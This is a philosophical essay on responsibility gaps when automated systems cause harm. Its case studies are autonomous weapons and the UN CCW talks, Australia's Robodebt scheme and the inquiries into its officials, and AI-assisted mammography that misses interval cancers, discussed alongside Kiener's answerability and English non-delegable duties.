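A machine may cause harm without anyone having done wrong. Demirtas (2025), in *AI responsibility gap*, accepts that AI sometimes causes harm for which nobody is responsible, but argues that this is neither new nor a problem. Matthias's first Mars vehicle supports the claim that such harm is not new. The vehicle did not learn, nobody was to blame for its loss, and Matthias did not think the loss threatened anyone's moral framework. Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023), in *The risks of autonomous machines*, deny that responsibility gaps exist. They argue that when a machine causes harm, either nobody deserves blame or people such as designers, manufacturers or regulators are indirectly to blame.

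Sparrow grants that there are accidents in war, but would reply that this bombing was not one of them, because the system had full knowledge and bombed the soldiers anyway. The natural feeling that such an act must have a culprit probably comes from picturing a pilot in the cockpit, but under premise 3 the machine is not like a pilot in the way that matters. A machine that cannot grasp why killing prisoners is wrong is in that respect more like a flood than a murderer. So the fact that a human who did the same thing would be guilty is not enough to establish premise 4.

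Unlike a flood, however, the aircraft was there because an army put it there. Sparrow's remarks about respect are more persuasive here. Sparrow compares autonomous weapons to anti-personnel mines, which kill whoever steps on them without anyone having decided that this person should die. An army that is content with this does not much care whom it kills. The complaint is about the choice of such a weapon, so it would stand even if every death, taken alone, looked like an accident.

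This kind of respect seems to require answerability more than culpability. After the bombing, the army could find out why the aircraft attacked, publish the test results, say who decided to send it and why, and pay compensation. The relatives would then have most of what Sparrow says they are owed, even if the investigation cleared everyone. An officer might also choose to take responsibility without being at fault. It would be insulting for the army to say that the computer did it and that nobody can find out why.

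Tigard (2021) also denies that there is a gap, arguing in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* that moral responsibility is a flexible process that can accommodate new kinds of technology. This flexibility is welcome if it means asking more of designers and commanders, but less helpful if it means directing some of our reactions at the machine, since nothing an aircraft could output would matter to a bereaved family.

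Hindriks and Veluwenkamp think the real problem is a control gap, which arises when designers fail to keep the risk posed by an autonomous machine morally acceptable. On this view, the main question about Sparrow's aircraft would be whether anyone should have let it fly. That seems a better question for an army to ask before a war than whom it could put on trial afterwards. The idea of a control gap also explains why a weapon that kills prisoners on every tenth mission would be unacceptable even if a general had agreed in advance to take all the blame.

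Accountability matters as well as risk. Suppose two aircraft are equally unlikely to attack surrendering soldiers, but only one keeps a record that lets investigators reconstruct what happened. An army should prefer that one because the record makes it easier to hold someone responsible for any deaths.

Gogoshin (2024), in *A way forward for responsibility in the age of AI*, questions the purpose of blame. Philosophers have said that blame serves to deter wrongdoing, make people more sensitive to moral reasons, seek remorse from the wrongdoer, or register a protest. Gogoshin argues that AI does not threaten what is really valuable here, and that existing practices of blame were already flawed and harmful. On this view, the people behind an AI system and their agendas deserve more attention than the system's opacity. Even someone less sceptical about blame can accept this focus on people in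 the case of weapons. Punishing an aircraft would not deter anyone, but the prospect of an inquiry might well make a general or a contractor more careful.

### The wish to punish somebody

In *Robots, law and the retribution gap*, Danaher (2016) starts from the idea that people may want punishment even when nobody deserves it. When someone is killed, people look for a wrongdoer to punish. If a robot did the killing, it is not a suitable target, and its makers and users may not deserve punishment either. The result is a retribution gap, in which people want to punish someone but nobody is fit to be punished. As Gogoshin explains the worry, the public expects the law to manage this desire, and may lose trust in the law if it cannot. Danaher also feared that people would settle on a scapegoat.

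This argument does not need premise 4, because it claims only that people will want someone to be held responsible, not that anyone ought to be. Showing that they are wrong to want this therefore does not help much. Kraaijeveld (2020) tried to debunk the intuitions behind retribution, but Gogoshin doubts that this addresses Danaher's concern. Gogoshin thinks Königs does better by pointing out that courts can impose penalties for forward-looking reasons, such as preventing the next death, and that these penalties can satisfy the public's desire for justice. Grounding the whole fleet and fining the manufacturer might satisfy many people, but a widow might still want to see someone on trial, and the officer who gave the order would be the obvious person.

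Danaher (2022) later argued, in *Tragic choices and the virtue of techno-responsibility gaps*, that some responsibility gaps are welcome. Some moral choices are tragic because every option leaves a serious claim unmet. A doctor with two dying patients and one ventilator might face such a choice. People cope with these choices by persuading themselves that they are not really tragic, by handing them to somebody else, or by making them and living with the consequences. They can hand a choice to a machine without burdening another person, but only if they accept that sometimes nobody will be responsible.

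This argument may have some merit for hospitals, but it doesn't apply to Sparrow's example, because whether to bomb soldiers who are surrendering is not a dilemma. Whether to strike a rocket launcher beside a school is a better example of a dilemma in war, and many commanders would no doubt be glad to leave that decision to software. But their reluctance to strike also gives them a reason to wait until the children have gone home, so an army that spared them the decision might bomb more schools.

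### What survives

The ambitious version of the argument, that autonomous weapons by their nature leave no human responsible for what they do, fails at premise 2. Programmers who ignored bad test results and officers who knowingly took an unreasonable risk are to blame, no matter which soldiers the aircraft killed.

A weaker version of the argument survives. Everybody can take reasonable care and the aircraft may still kill surrendering soldiers, in which case nobody is to blame for their deaths. That alone is a reason to investigate and compensate, as after other accidents, but not nearly enough reason to ban the weapon. It becomes a serious objection when nobody can predict what sort of mistakes the weapon will make, or work out afterwards why it made one. Officers cannot take reasonable care with such a weapon, and their government cannot explain the deaths. But a government that fielded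 it anyway would be to blame for doing so.

### The United Nations talks

Governments have been debating these questions in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 states parties. According to EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), their group of experts adopted a report by consensus on 4 September 2026 on elements that a future agreement might contain. The report describes a lethal autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and technology that can identify, select and engage a target with lethal force, without intervention by a human operator. Both Sparrow's aircraft and a much simpler machine that fires at anything matching a stored pattern would fit this description.

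An earlier draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), held that states and individuals remain responsible at all times for their decisions about these weapons, since "responsibility and accountability cannot be transferred to machines". This agrees with premise 3 and with the default in contract law that delegating the work does not transfer the duty. It does not by itself refute the modest version of the argument, because an officer can be responsible for a decision and still have made it well.

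The draft's practical measures do more to address premise 2. Under the draft, states should limit the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of attacks a weapon can make on its own. They should ensure that it can be switched off in time and cannot significantly change its mission parameters without human intervention, including through real-time machine learning. This last measure would rule out the kind of learning Matthias worried about, but only for mission parameters. States should also provide training and make the controls understandable to operators, and they must have effective ways to investigate incidents that may have broken the law.

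Drafters disagreed about whether to require that the weapons' effects be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable to the people responsible for using them. The December 2025 draft left this requirement out, and Human Rights Watch objected in its *Statement to CCW GGE consultation on lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2026). The chair had put the four concepts back by the group's final session, according to an automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). Russia's delegate said there that the concepts were unclear and that the paragraph on investigations should be deleted because it interfered in states' internal affairs. Pakistan's delegate replied that nobody can establish individual accountability or investigate an attack effectively without traceability and explainability, which is correct if the modest version of the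 argument is right.

The American delegate objected to a phrase about civilians being the object of an attack "by" autonomous weapons. The delegate said that weapons are not persons, so the text should say "by means of" instead. This small change makes it clear that a person is attacking.

Campaigners want the text to go further. Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Box V* (2026) argues that meaningful responsibility requires meaningful human control. This is too strong as a claim about blame, because an officer can be to blame for giving up control. It is more plausible as a claim about what armies should do, because an officer who has kept control can prevent the killing.

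Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) said that the September report did not fully reflect the progress states had made but was a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty. Morales (2026), in the Spanish press report *Robots asesinos sin líneas rojas*, wrote that the September report defined the weapons while diluting control over them. According to another United Nations transcript, Türkiye was ready to join the consensus only on the understanding that the text created no new legal obligations.

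The next step was a review conference in November. ThePrint reported in March that Russia and the United States, among others, oppose a new binding agreement because they say existing law is enough, while other states want new rules to close what they see as gaps in accountability. Midway through the conference, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favor of a binding agreement, in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. But the delegates could not agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding ban, according to Ziegler (2026), in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*. The experts will continue drafting rules until 2028 and recommend whether they should be binding, according to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026).

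## Robodebt: a fixed rule that carried out a government's duty

Robodebt is the popular name for a scheme that the Australian government ran from 2015 to 2019 to recover overpaid welfare benefits. Matthias and Sparrow worried about machines whose behaviour nobody can predict, but anyone could have checked Robodebt's central rule with a calculator. The government used it to claim $1.73 billion from more than 400,000 people without any lawful basis, according to Mortgage Business. (All sums here are in Australian dollars.)

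The Department of Human Services, which paid benefits through its agency Centrelink, designed and ran the scheme. The Department of Social Services handled welfare policy and legislation. A Royal Commission, a public inquiry with power to compel evidence, reported on both departments in 2023.

### How the rule worked

Australian law bases most welfare payments on what a person earns in each fortnight, and recipients report their earnings every fortnight. The tax office had annual figures. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), the system divided a person's annual wages evenly across 26 fortnights and compared each share with what the person had reported. If the share was larger, the department invited the person to show that they had not under-reported. If they failed to, it demanded money back.

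Suppose a woman earns $2,000 a fortnight in a warehouse from July, when the Australian tax year begins, until the end of December. She makes $26,000 and claims no benefits. The job then ends, and for the next 13 fortnights she truthfully reports no earnings and receives a benefit of $500 a fortnight. To keep the arithmetic simple, say that the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar above $100 that a person earns in a fortnight.

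| | What happened | What the rule implied |
|---|---|---|
| Fortnightly wages, July to December | $2,000 | $1,000 |
| Fortnightly wages, January to June | $0 | $1,000 |
| Correct benefit per fortnight, January to June | $500 | $50 |
| Overpayment per fortnight | $0 | $450 |
| Total debt over 13 fortnights | $0 | $5,850 |

She owes nothing and gets a bill for $5,850.

Suppose a man does cheat. He has no wages or benefits until the end of December, then earns $2,000 a fortnight while claiming the benefit and reporting no income. He is entitled to none of the $6,500 he receives. The rule gives him the same $5,850 debt as the woman, because their annual wages and fortnightly reports are identical. Those figures cannot establish a debt, because they don't distinguish a person who owes money from one who doesn't.

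Averaging works for someone who earns the same amount every fortnight. Before Robodebt, officials used it fairly rarely, usually with the recipient's agreement and alongside other information that made the result credible. The department had good evidence that averaging was unreliable without those precautions. According to a summary of the Royal Commission's findings released by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, a 2014 internal analysis found that just over 95% of debts calculated by averaging differed from the amount staff had worked out by hand. Some of those differences may have been small, but a government demanding repayment needs the correct amount.

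The department later said that about 80% of the letters it sent in the second half of 2016 had resulted in a debt. Critics called the remaining 20% the error rate. The true rate was probably higher, since the 80% could include debts that existed only because of income averaging.

### Establishing a debt and hearing the person

A government should establish that someone owes money before demanding it. This is a duty to achieve a result, so a program with that person's payslips could have fulfilled it. Robodebt's software did its arithmetic correctly but did not have the payslips.

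The government also ought to hear the person before it decides. Software can collect an answer, but hearing someone means giving them a fair chance to answer and taking what they say into account. Schneider's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* reports that the letters gave no phone number or reasons, and that recipients had to find payslips and bank statements. The scheme reached back to the 2010–11 tax year, so a letter in 2016 might concern a casual job from five years earlier. Some people apparently had no hearing at all. Michael West Media's *‘Grossly disappointing’* (2026) describes how Centrelink took $11,500 without warning from the bank account of Felicity de Somerville, a Melbourne mother, in 2017.

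This reversed the burden of proof. Recipients had to prove that they did not owe a debt, and the department treated silence as evidence that they did. Officials defended averaging as a "last resort" for people who supplied no better information. But about 60% of the people in a 2015 pilot did not respond to the department, far more than the budget planners had assumed, so officials could expect to use averaging routinely.

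In early 2017 the minister for human services, Alan Tudge, had the department put a person back into the process by adding a manual step before it calculated a debt by averaging. This did not solve the problem, because an official who has the same annual figure and no payslips cannot do better than the software. The scheme remained unlawful for nearly three more years.

### Repayments and settlements

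The department stopped relying solely on averaging in November 2019, two months after the government's Solicitor-General advised that parts of the process broke social security law. By then it had wrongly recovered more than $750 million from 381,000 people, according to The New Daily (2023). In 2020 the government cancelled every debt based on averaging, and Scott Morrison, by then prime minister, apologised.

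The government also settled a class action that year. The settlement included $112 million in compensation, and most of the $1.2 billion total reported in the press was refunds and cancelled debts. The claimants later went back to court with evidence the Royal Commission had uncovered, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay them another $475 million.

Robodebt lost money even before the refunds. The government had expected it to save $4.7 billion, but it saved $406 million and cost $971 million to run (InQld, 2023). Taxpayers bore those losses and paid the compensation, so the settlements provide very little evidence of which ministers or officials were to blame.

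### What ministers, officials and lawyers knew

In 2014 a lawyer at Social Services advised that debts calculated by averaging might not be consistent with the law. In January 2015 colleagues there told Human Services that the proposal needed new legislation. Mark Withnell, a senior manager at Human Services, then removed the words "averaging" and "smoothing" from a brief for Morrison, then the minister for social services. The proposal that went to a Cabinet committee in March included an assurance that how officials assessed income would not change.

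The Royal Commission referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, a federal watchdog. The watchdog at first declined to investigate. Its inspector then found that the head of the watchdog had mishandled a conflict of interest, and a deputy with no such conflict took over the case. The two bodies reached rather different conclusions:

| Person | Royal Commission, 2023 | National Anti-Corruption Commission, 2026 |
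|---|---|---|
| Scott Morrison, minister for social services | Allowed Cabinet to be misled by not making an obvious inquiry | Not corrupt |
| Kathryn Campbell, head of Human Services | Knew the Cabinet proposal was misleading and stayed silent | Not corrupt |
| Mark Withnell, senior manager at Human Services | Deliberately tried to mislead Cabinet | Corrupt: intentionally misled officials at Social Services |
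| Serena Wilson, deputy head of Social Services | Concealed legal advice from the Ombudsman | Corrupt: intentionally misled the Ombudsman |
| Catherine Halbert, senior official at Social Services | Helped to mislead the Ombudsman | Not corrupt |
| Annette Musolino, chief lawyer at Human Services | Did not warn her superiors how weak the legal case was | Not corrupt |

The two bodies differed partly because the watchdog was looking for corruption. It agreed with many of the Royal Commission's criticisms of how the departments had run the scheme, but the two also disagreed about whether Morrison was at fault. A brief he signed in February 2015 indicated that the proposal needed legislation, but the version he took to Cabinet in March indicated that it did not. The Royal Commission thought he should have asked why. The watchdog replied that this was one of 51 proposals in his portfolio's budget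 submission, that ministers had to rely on their departments, and that officials would probably have reassured him if he had asked. In *Statement regarding NACC rejection of Robodebt Royal Commission findings regarding Morrison conduct*, Morrison (2026) welcomed the watchdog's conclusions.

The number of proposals is a serious excuse for not asking. He would probably have been reassured if he had asked, but this is a weaker excuse, because it affects whether a question would have stopped Robodebt and not whether he should have asked it. Similarly, a night watchman who skips his rounds is careless even if a burglar would have got past him anyway.

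The Royal Commission judged other ministers differently according to what they knew. It accepted that Marise Payne, the minister for human services in 2015, was entitled to rely on the assurance in the Cabinet proposal. It thought Christian Porter, a later minister for social services, should at least have asked to see the legal advice. It was harshest about Tudge, and called his use of information about recipients in the media to discourage criticism an abuse of power. By July 2017 Tudge also knew that at least two people had died by suicide and that their families believed the scheme was a factor, but he did not order a comprehensive review.

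Lawyers could also have stopped the scheme. According to the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's summary, Anne Pulford, who had worked on the 2014 advice, wrote a second opinion in 2017 that defended averaging as a last resort. The Royal Commission found that this opinion was wrong, that she most likely knew it, and that pressure from a colleague influenced her. It also found that Musolino failed to recommend independent legal advice because she knew her superiors did not want it.

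Few people have faced personal consequences. In 2024 the Australian Public Service Commission found that twelve current and former officials had together broken the public service's code of conduct 97 times. The anti-corruption watchdog did not refer Withnell or Wilson for prosecution, because a criminal court could not hear some of their key admissions and the remaining evidence was too weak to prove an offence beyond reasonable doubt.

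### The problem of many hands

The political theorist Dennis Thompson named the problem of many hands in 1980, with government officials in mind. He argued for judging officials one by one, according to what they contributed and whether ignorance or compulsion excuses them. He did not think it was enough simply to blame the person at the top, who may have known little, or the whole group, since blaming everyone treats the clerk who objected like the manager who ignored the objection.

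Responsibility for Robodebt is hard to assign because the relevant knowledge was split between two departments. Jason Ryman and Scott Britton, two of the officials who developed the idea at Human Services, knew that it relied on averaging but honestly believed that this was lawful, since the department had long used averaging in some cases. Officials at Social Services knew the law better, but some of them believed, at least for a time, that Human Services had dropped averaging. Someone who knew only how the scheme worked, or only the law, had an excuse, though a weaker one if they could easily have asked. Withnell had no such excuse, because according to the watchdog he told two officials at Social Services that the scheme would not involve averaging when he knew that it would.

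Mark Bovens, who studies public administration, later set out four ways to assign responsibility in a large organisation: to the organisation itself, to whoever is in charge, to all the members together, or to each individual for their own part. Australia used most of these. The state paid the compensation, the Royal Commission left it to Parliament and the voters to judge Payne's political responsibility for her department, and investigators examined individuals. All four approaches are useful, but only examining each individual's part can distinguish Withnell's responsibility from Ryman's.

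On Bovens's account of public accountability, officials explain themselves to a forum that can question them and pass judgement, and they may face consequences. Robodebt had such a forum in 2017, when the Commonwealth Ombudsman investigated whether the scheme was lawful. Social Services at first withheld the 2014 legal advice, then sent it with a false explanation. The department's head, unaware of that advice, assured the Ombudsman in a letter that the scheme complied with the law. The Ombudsman gave the letter considerable weight, and both departments then cited the Ombudsman's report as evidence that the scheme was lawful.

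In March 2017 the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which reviewed individual decisions, held in one person's case that income averaging was not enough to prove a debt. The department did not appeal, and kept using averaging to charge other people.

### Whether learning causes the gap

Llorca Albareda (2025), in *Uncovering the gap*, argues that the responsibility gaps people attribute to AI are older problems. Depending on how we understand an AI system's agency, either the gap is a problem of many hands, or we should give up on individual responsibility here and accept that a collective can be responsible. This account fits Robodebt quite well, because investigators found that dozens of people had each done part of the work and that the government was answerable for all of it, although the nickname implies that a robot was to blame.

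It does not describe every case, though. A retired engineer might build a robot lawnmower that learns, test it carefully for a year and then use it in her own garden, where it injures a neighbour in a way that no test had suggested. She is the only person involved, so the case has neither many hands nor a collective. If nobody is responsible for the injury and somebody should be, this gap does not reduce to either of Llorca Albareda's problems. He could reply that the injury is an ordinary accident for which nobody has to be responsible. That may be right, but his reduction needs this separate argument to cover her case.

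Robodebt does not refute Matthias either. He claimed that a machine's learning can leave nobody responsible, and other things can also make responsibility hard to assign. The case supports him in one way, because the rule was fixed, so officials could foresee the false debts and there were people to blame. *AI and Responsibility* (2025) argues that AI leads to an abundance of responsibility instead of a gap, and "abundance" seems the better word for Robodebt. It was hard to prove who had known what. Bernard Murphy, a federal judge, observed in 2021 that ministers and senior officials should have known that averaging was unreliable, but that it was quite another thing to prove they knew the scheme was unlawful.

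The case suggests that a government cannot avoid these problems just by using simple, predictable software. A predictable rule helps only if the people who can predict its effects tell those who have to approve it. Software that learned from data would not have given the officials much of an excuse either. Their 2014 analysis compared the rule's results with debts that staff had calculated by hand, and they could have tested a neural network in the same way. Anyone who saw a 95% mismatch and went ahead would have been to blame in either case.

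The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that when the government automates decisions, it should let independent experts examine its rules and algorithms and give people a clear way to have a decision reviewed. For Robodebt, publishing the rule early might have been enough. Peter Whiteford, a professor at the Australian National University, warned about averaging in 2017 but told ANU Reporter that he had thought at the time the department could not possibly have done it. Publication would help less with a neural network because, as Matthias noted, people can judge one only by testing it. Experts would also need to see test results, which the department already had for Robodebt in 2014.

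## A missed tumour: answering for harm without being at fault

Robodebt went wrong because officials ignored things they knew or could easily have found out. In cancer screening, a patient may go home with an unnoticed tumour even when everyone has taken proper care. No one is to blame in that case, but the hospital would still be wrong to act as if her illness didn't concern it, though it is harder to say who owes her what.

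### What a good screening programme misses

In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each mammogram, an X-ray of the breast. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers et al., 2026) compared this practice with one in which software first scored each scan from 1 to 10. Two radiologists then read the scans that scored 10, and only one read the rest. The researchers randomly assigned 105,915 women to one practice or the other between April 2021 and December 2022, according to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*.

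The trial's main question was about interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening is due. The figures below come from HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026), epocrates and two reviews, *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* and *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*.

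| | With AI | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers that screening caught) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer whom screening cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The software also cut the radiologists' reading work by 44%. But screening with AI still missed about one cancer in five. Around 82 women in the AI group had an interval cancer, compared with 93 in the other group, a difference that could be due to chance.

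Failing to detect many of these cancers was probably not a mistake. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025), radiologists re-examined the earlier scans of 119 women with interval cancers. In 82 cases they saw no sign of cancer even in hindsight. The other 37 were potentially missed. Better software may not help much with either kind. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* found that, in Norwegian data, a newer version of one product gave its top score to 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists had caught at screening, up from 87.1%. For interval cancers, the figure stayed at about 45%.

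Suppose an English hospital tests software of this kind thoroughly and adopts the Swedish procedure. A 57-year-old woman comes for screening. The software gives her scan a score of 4, so one radiologist reads it, carefully, and sees nothing wrong. Fourteen months later the woman finds a lump. Reviewers re-examine the scan and can make out a faint shadow, but agree that a competent radiologist could have missed it.

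Under the old procedure, a second radiologist would also have read the scan and might have noticed the shadow. The hospital can truthfully tell the patient that the new procedure finds more cancers, but not that it was better for her.

### The lorry driver

The philosopher Bernard Williams described a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. The driver is sober and alert, and the child runs into the road. People try to console him by saying he could not have helped it, and they are right. But they would think less of him if he agreed too quickly and carried on working.

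Williams called what the driver feels "agent-regret". A bystander can be terribly sorry that the child died, but only the driver can be sorry that he killed the child, and only he will feel that he has to do something about it. Williams thought there was "something special about his relation to this happening" that the driver's innocence does not remove.

The radiologist will probably feel agent-regret when she hears about the lump, since she looked straight at the shadow. Her position differs slightly from the driver's, because he killed the child, whereas she failed to stop a disease. The software engineers' position differs even more. They have never seen this patient's scan, and they knew their product would give low scores to some women with cancer, while the driver did not expect to hit anyone.

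Agent-regret is also only a feeling. It may explain why a decent radiologist would want to talk to the patient, but it doesn't show that the patient is entitled to insist on it.

### Moral entanglement

In *Mind the Gap*, Goetze (2022) tries to derive duties from cases like the lorry driver's. Goetze accepts the responsibility gap argument's conclusion that nobody may be to blame when an autonomous system does harm, but thinks developers must take responsibility anyway.

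Parents show how someone can answer for harm without being at fault. If a child at a family dinner angrily pours hot gravy into a cousin's lap, the parents should apologise, check that the cousin is all right and help to clean up. Although they did not pour the gravy, they would misunderstand something about being parents if they only told the child off, as a stranger at the next table might. Goetze says that they are morally entangled with the child's behaviour, because nobody can cleanly separate the child's own part in it from the effects of years of upbringing. An entangled person has reason to take on some of the duties that someone at fault would have. The stronger the entanglement, the stronger the reason, and at some point it becomes an obligation.

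Developers are entangled with their software in a similar way. They choose the training data, decide what the system will learn to optimise and judge when training is finished, so their choices affect everything it does later, even if they could not have predicted any particular result. When it does harm, they should help the victims make sense of what happened, try to put things right, and change the system or the way they build such systems. Entanglement also entitles them to some credit when the software does well, much as the owner of a heroic dog may accept congratulations. On this account, the engineers may take some pride in the extra cancers the Swedish procedure finds, but they can't then say the missed ones have nothing to do with them.

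It may be unfair to ask people who did nothing wrong to take responsibility. Goetze thinks that doing so can include feeling bad and apologising, yet the engineers in the example were as careful as anyone could ask. With another such patient every month or so, they could feel ashamed for the rest of their lives, which is a lot to ask of someone for building a product that saves lives. Asking them to explain how they tested the software and to find out whether it tends to miss shadows of this kind is much less demanding. The objection therefore counts against some of the duties on Goetze's list more than others. It also suggests that the company should carry most of them, because it can pay for an investigation and doesn't suffer shame.

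Goetze's explanation of why the duties arise is less convincing. Goetze traces entanglement to uncertainty about where one's own agency ends, which in the lorry driver's case is uncertainty about what the driver might have done differently. But if a camera in the cab proved that no driver could have stopped in time, that uncertainty would be gone, and he would still feel that he had to write to the parents. His duty seems to arise simply because he was driving.

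Goetze also holds that entanglement is stronger when the connection is more central to a person's identity. An engineer who lives for her work would then owe the patient more than a colleague who does it for the money, which seems backwards. Goetze could better argue that developers should answer for the harm because they are often in the best position to foresee and correct a system's faults. That reason applies equally to both engineers, but it doesn't depend on entanglement.

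### Taking responsibility by saying so

The philosopher Maximilian Kiener has made two proposals that do not rely on uncertainty. One is that people can make themselves responsible by declaring that they are. Kiener (2025), in *Moral responsibility and artificial intelligence*, treats this as a normative power, meaning an ability to change what people owe one another just by communicating the intention to do so. Promising is a familiar example, since if I promise to help you move house, I owe you help that I did not owe you before.

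In the same way, the hospital's head of screening could tell the patient, "I will answer for this." She would then owe the patient an explanation, and perhaps an apology and some follow-up. She would not become blameworthy, since nobody can become guilty just by saying so. Kiener restricts this power to people who had some part in making or using the system. A stranger who claimed responsibility for the missed tumour would only insult the patient.

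Kiener thinks the patient has reason to care whether anyone owes her an explanation, as well as whether she gets one. If the hospital owes her an explanation, she can insist on it or decide she would rather not go through it all again. That gives her a say in what happens next, after months in which other people have made most of the decisions.

The obvious objection is that declaring responsibility is easy. Chief executives regularly take full responsibility and then carry on as before. Declarations are also voluntary, so the people with the most to hide can keep quiet while somebody kinder takes responsibility. In *AI and Responsibility*, Kiener says the strongest objection to the proposal is that nobody can create responsibility out of nothing.

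A hospital could deal with much of this by making the commitment part of the job of running the screening programme. The person in that job would agree in advance to meet any patient with an interval cancer who asks, bring the scan and the software's score, and explain what the reviewers found. If the meeting never took place, the patient would have somebody to complain to. But the duty would then come from the role, and the patient would mostly learn whom to contact from what she was told.

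### Too many people who must answer

Kiener's other proposal is that people involved in a harm often owe an answer whether or not they volunteer. He calls this strict moral answerability. A person is answerable for a harm if two conditions hold:

- The person caused the harm or contributed to it.
- The person already had an obligation to guard against harm of that kind.

"Strict" means that fault is not required. The lorry driver meets both conditions, since he hit the child and every driver has an obligation to guard against accidents. He therefore owes the parents an answer, though it may be very short. He might say that he did everything he could and it was not enough. Unlike a defendant under strict liability, he can still clear himself by showing that he was careful.

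Kiener's argument for this starts from the legal philosopher John Gardner's view that a reason persists when someone fails to act on it. A parent who had good reason to take the children to the beach today, and couldn't, now has reason to do the next best thing, such as going tomorrow or at least saying sorry. The driver had reason to keep pedestrians safe. He can no longer keep this child safe, so Kiener argues that he should do the next best thing, and that answering to the parents is at least part of it. Treating the death as bad luck that has nothing to do with him would show contempt for them and add a second injury to the first. Kiener presents this as the best explanation of such cases but admits that the argument is not conclusive.

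With AI, many people meet the two conditions. Kiener imagines a self-driving car whose software, written by Carol, sometimes mistakes a gap in the fog for a clear road and speeds up. Its owner, Dan, has fitted tyres that save fuel but grip badly in the wet. One foggy day, the software and the tyres together cause a crash that neither would have caused alone. Kiener thinks Carol and Dan are each answerable for the whole crash. On his view, one person's responsibility doesn't shrink because others are responsible too, although someone who contributed less may have a weaker obligation to answer. The testers, the regulators and the people who designed the dashboard are also answerable, so there is an abundance of responsibility where other philosophers saw a gap.

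The account applies to the case of the woman with the shadow on her scan, if one accepts that failing to catch a cancer can contribute to the harm it does. It fits most interval cancers less well. In about two-thirds of the Swiss cases, the scan showed no sign of cancer, so even a perfect reading would have changed nothing and the first condition isn't met. A hospital that wants to know whether it has something to answer for has to start by reviewing the scan to find out which kind of case it was.

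Not all philosophers accept that answerability can be strict. David Shoemaker holds that people are answerable only for what reflects their judgement. The lorry driver endorses no reason for hitting children and has no reason to drive differently in future, so on Shoemaker's view he is not answerable for the death. Shoemaker may be using the word correctly, but it still seems reasonable for the parents to ask to hear from the driver.

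A defender of responsibility gaps could also accept everything Kiener says and reply that the gap remains, because none of the people who owe explanations is to blame. Kiener asks why we would still need blame if people were answering properly. Investigators could still blame anyone they found to be at fault. This seems right for the missed tumour, where anyone blamed would be a scapegoat. But a hospital might offer answers in place of an investigation. A patient might have a kind and candid meeting and never learn that the radiologist had been reading twice as many scans as she should.

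For Kiener, the difficulty is that nobody has the time to make forty people answer for one tumour, and picking out a few of them would be arbitrary and unjust. Part of his solution is to combine the two proposals. Someone who takes responsibility gives others permission to single them out, which removes the injustice.

That works if someone volunteers. If no one does, there is still a reason to choose the hospital. It invited the woman in, took the X-ray and undertook to have it read. She has never heard of the software company and had no say in whether to use its product. English law gives much the same reason for holding some organisations liable for work they hand to others.

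### Duties that the law will not let go of

The leading case is the UK Supreme Court's *Woodland v Essex County Council* (2013), also known as *Woodland v Swimming Teachers Association*. In July 2000 a ten-year-old girl got into difficulties during a school swimming lesson and suffered a serious brain injury. She alleged that the swimming teacher and the lifeguard had been negligent. Neither worked for the council responsible for her school; an independent contractor had supplied both.

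An employer is normally liable for the negligence of its employees (vicarious liability), but not for that of independent contractors. The girl's lawyers therefore argued that the council's duty to her was non-delegable, meaning that the council could pass on the work but would stay liable if the contractor did it badly. The lower courts struck out this part of her claim, but the Supreme Court restored it and left the question of whether anyone had been negligent to a trial.

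Lord Sumption, who gave the main judgment, set aside an older group of cases about unusually dangerous work and said that the rest had five features in common:

1. The claimant is a patient, a child or someone else who is especially vulnerable or dependent on the defendant's protection.
2. The two already had a relationship that put the claimant in the defendant's care, and from which a court can infer a positive duty to protect the claimant from harm.
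3. The claimant has no control over whether the defendant does the work itself or gets others to do it.
4. The defendant has handed a third party some function that is an integral part of that duty, together with the care or control of the claimant that goes with it.
5. The third party has been negligent in performing that very function, and not in some side matter.

Lady Hale explained the point with three imaginary girls, each hurt in a careless swimming lesson. The first attends an expensive private school, which owes her care under a contract. The second attends a state school that employs its own swimming teachers, and the third attends a state school that hires a contractor. Lady Hale thought an ordinary person would be baffled to learn that only the third girl could not sue her school. She thought they would be just as baffled if a patient could not sue a hospital because the careless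 nurse worked for an agency. The hospital has undertaken to look after the patient, and it does not discharge that duty merely by choosing apparently competent people.

Lord Sumption wanted to keep the exception narrow. He approved an earlier decision that a hospital was not liable for an independent laboratory's analysis of a tissue sample, since the hospital was not treating the patient. A woman who comes for screening is a less clear case. As far as anyone knows she is healthy, and she goes home the same day. But she depends entirely on the hospital to have her scan read, and reading it is the point of the visit, so the exception probably covers her. If the hospital had agreed only to take the X-ray and send it elsewhere, its duty might have ended there.

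### If the contractor is a piece of software

The woman with the faint shadow would get no compensation under *Woodland*, whether the hospital used software or a contractor, because a non-delegable duty is still a duty of care and everybody in her case was careful. On Kiener's view, however, the hospital may still owe her an answer.

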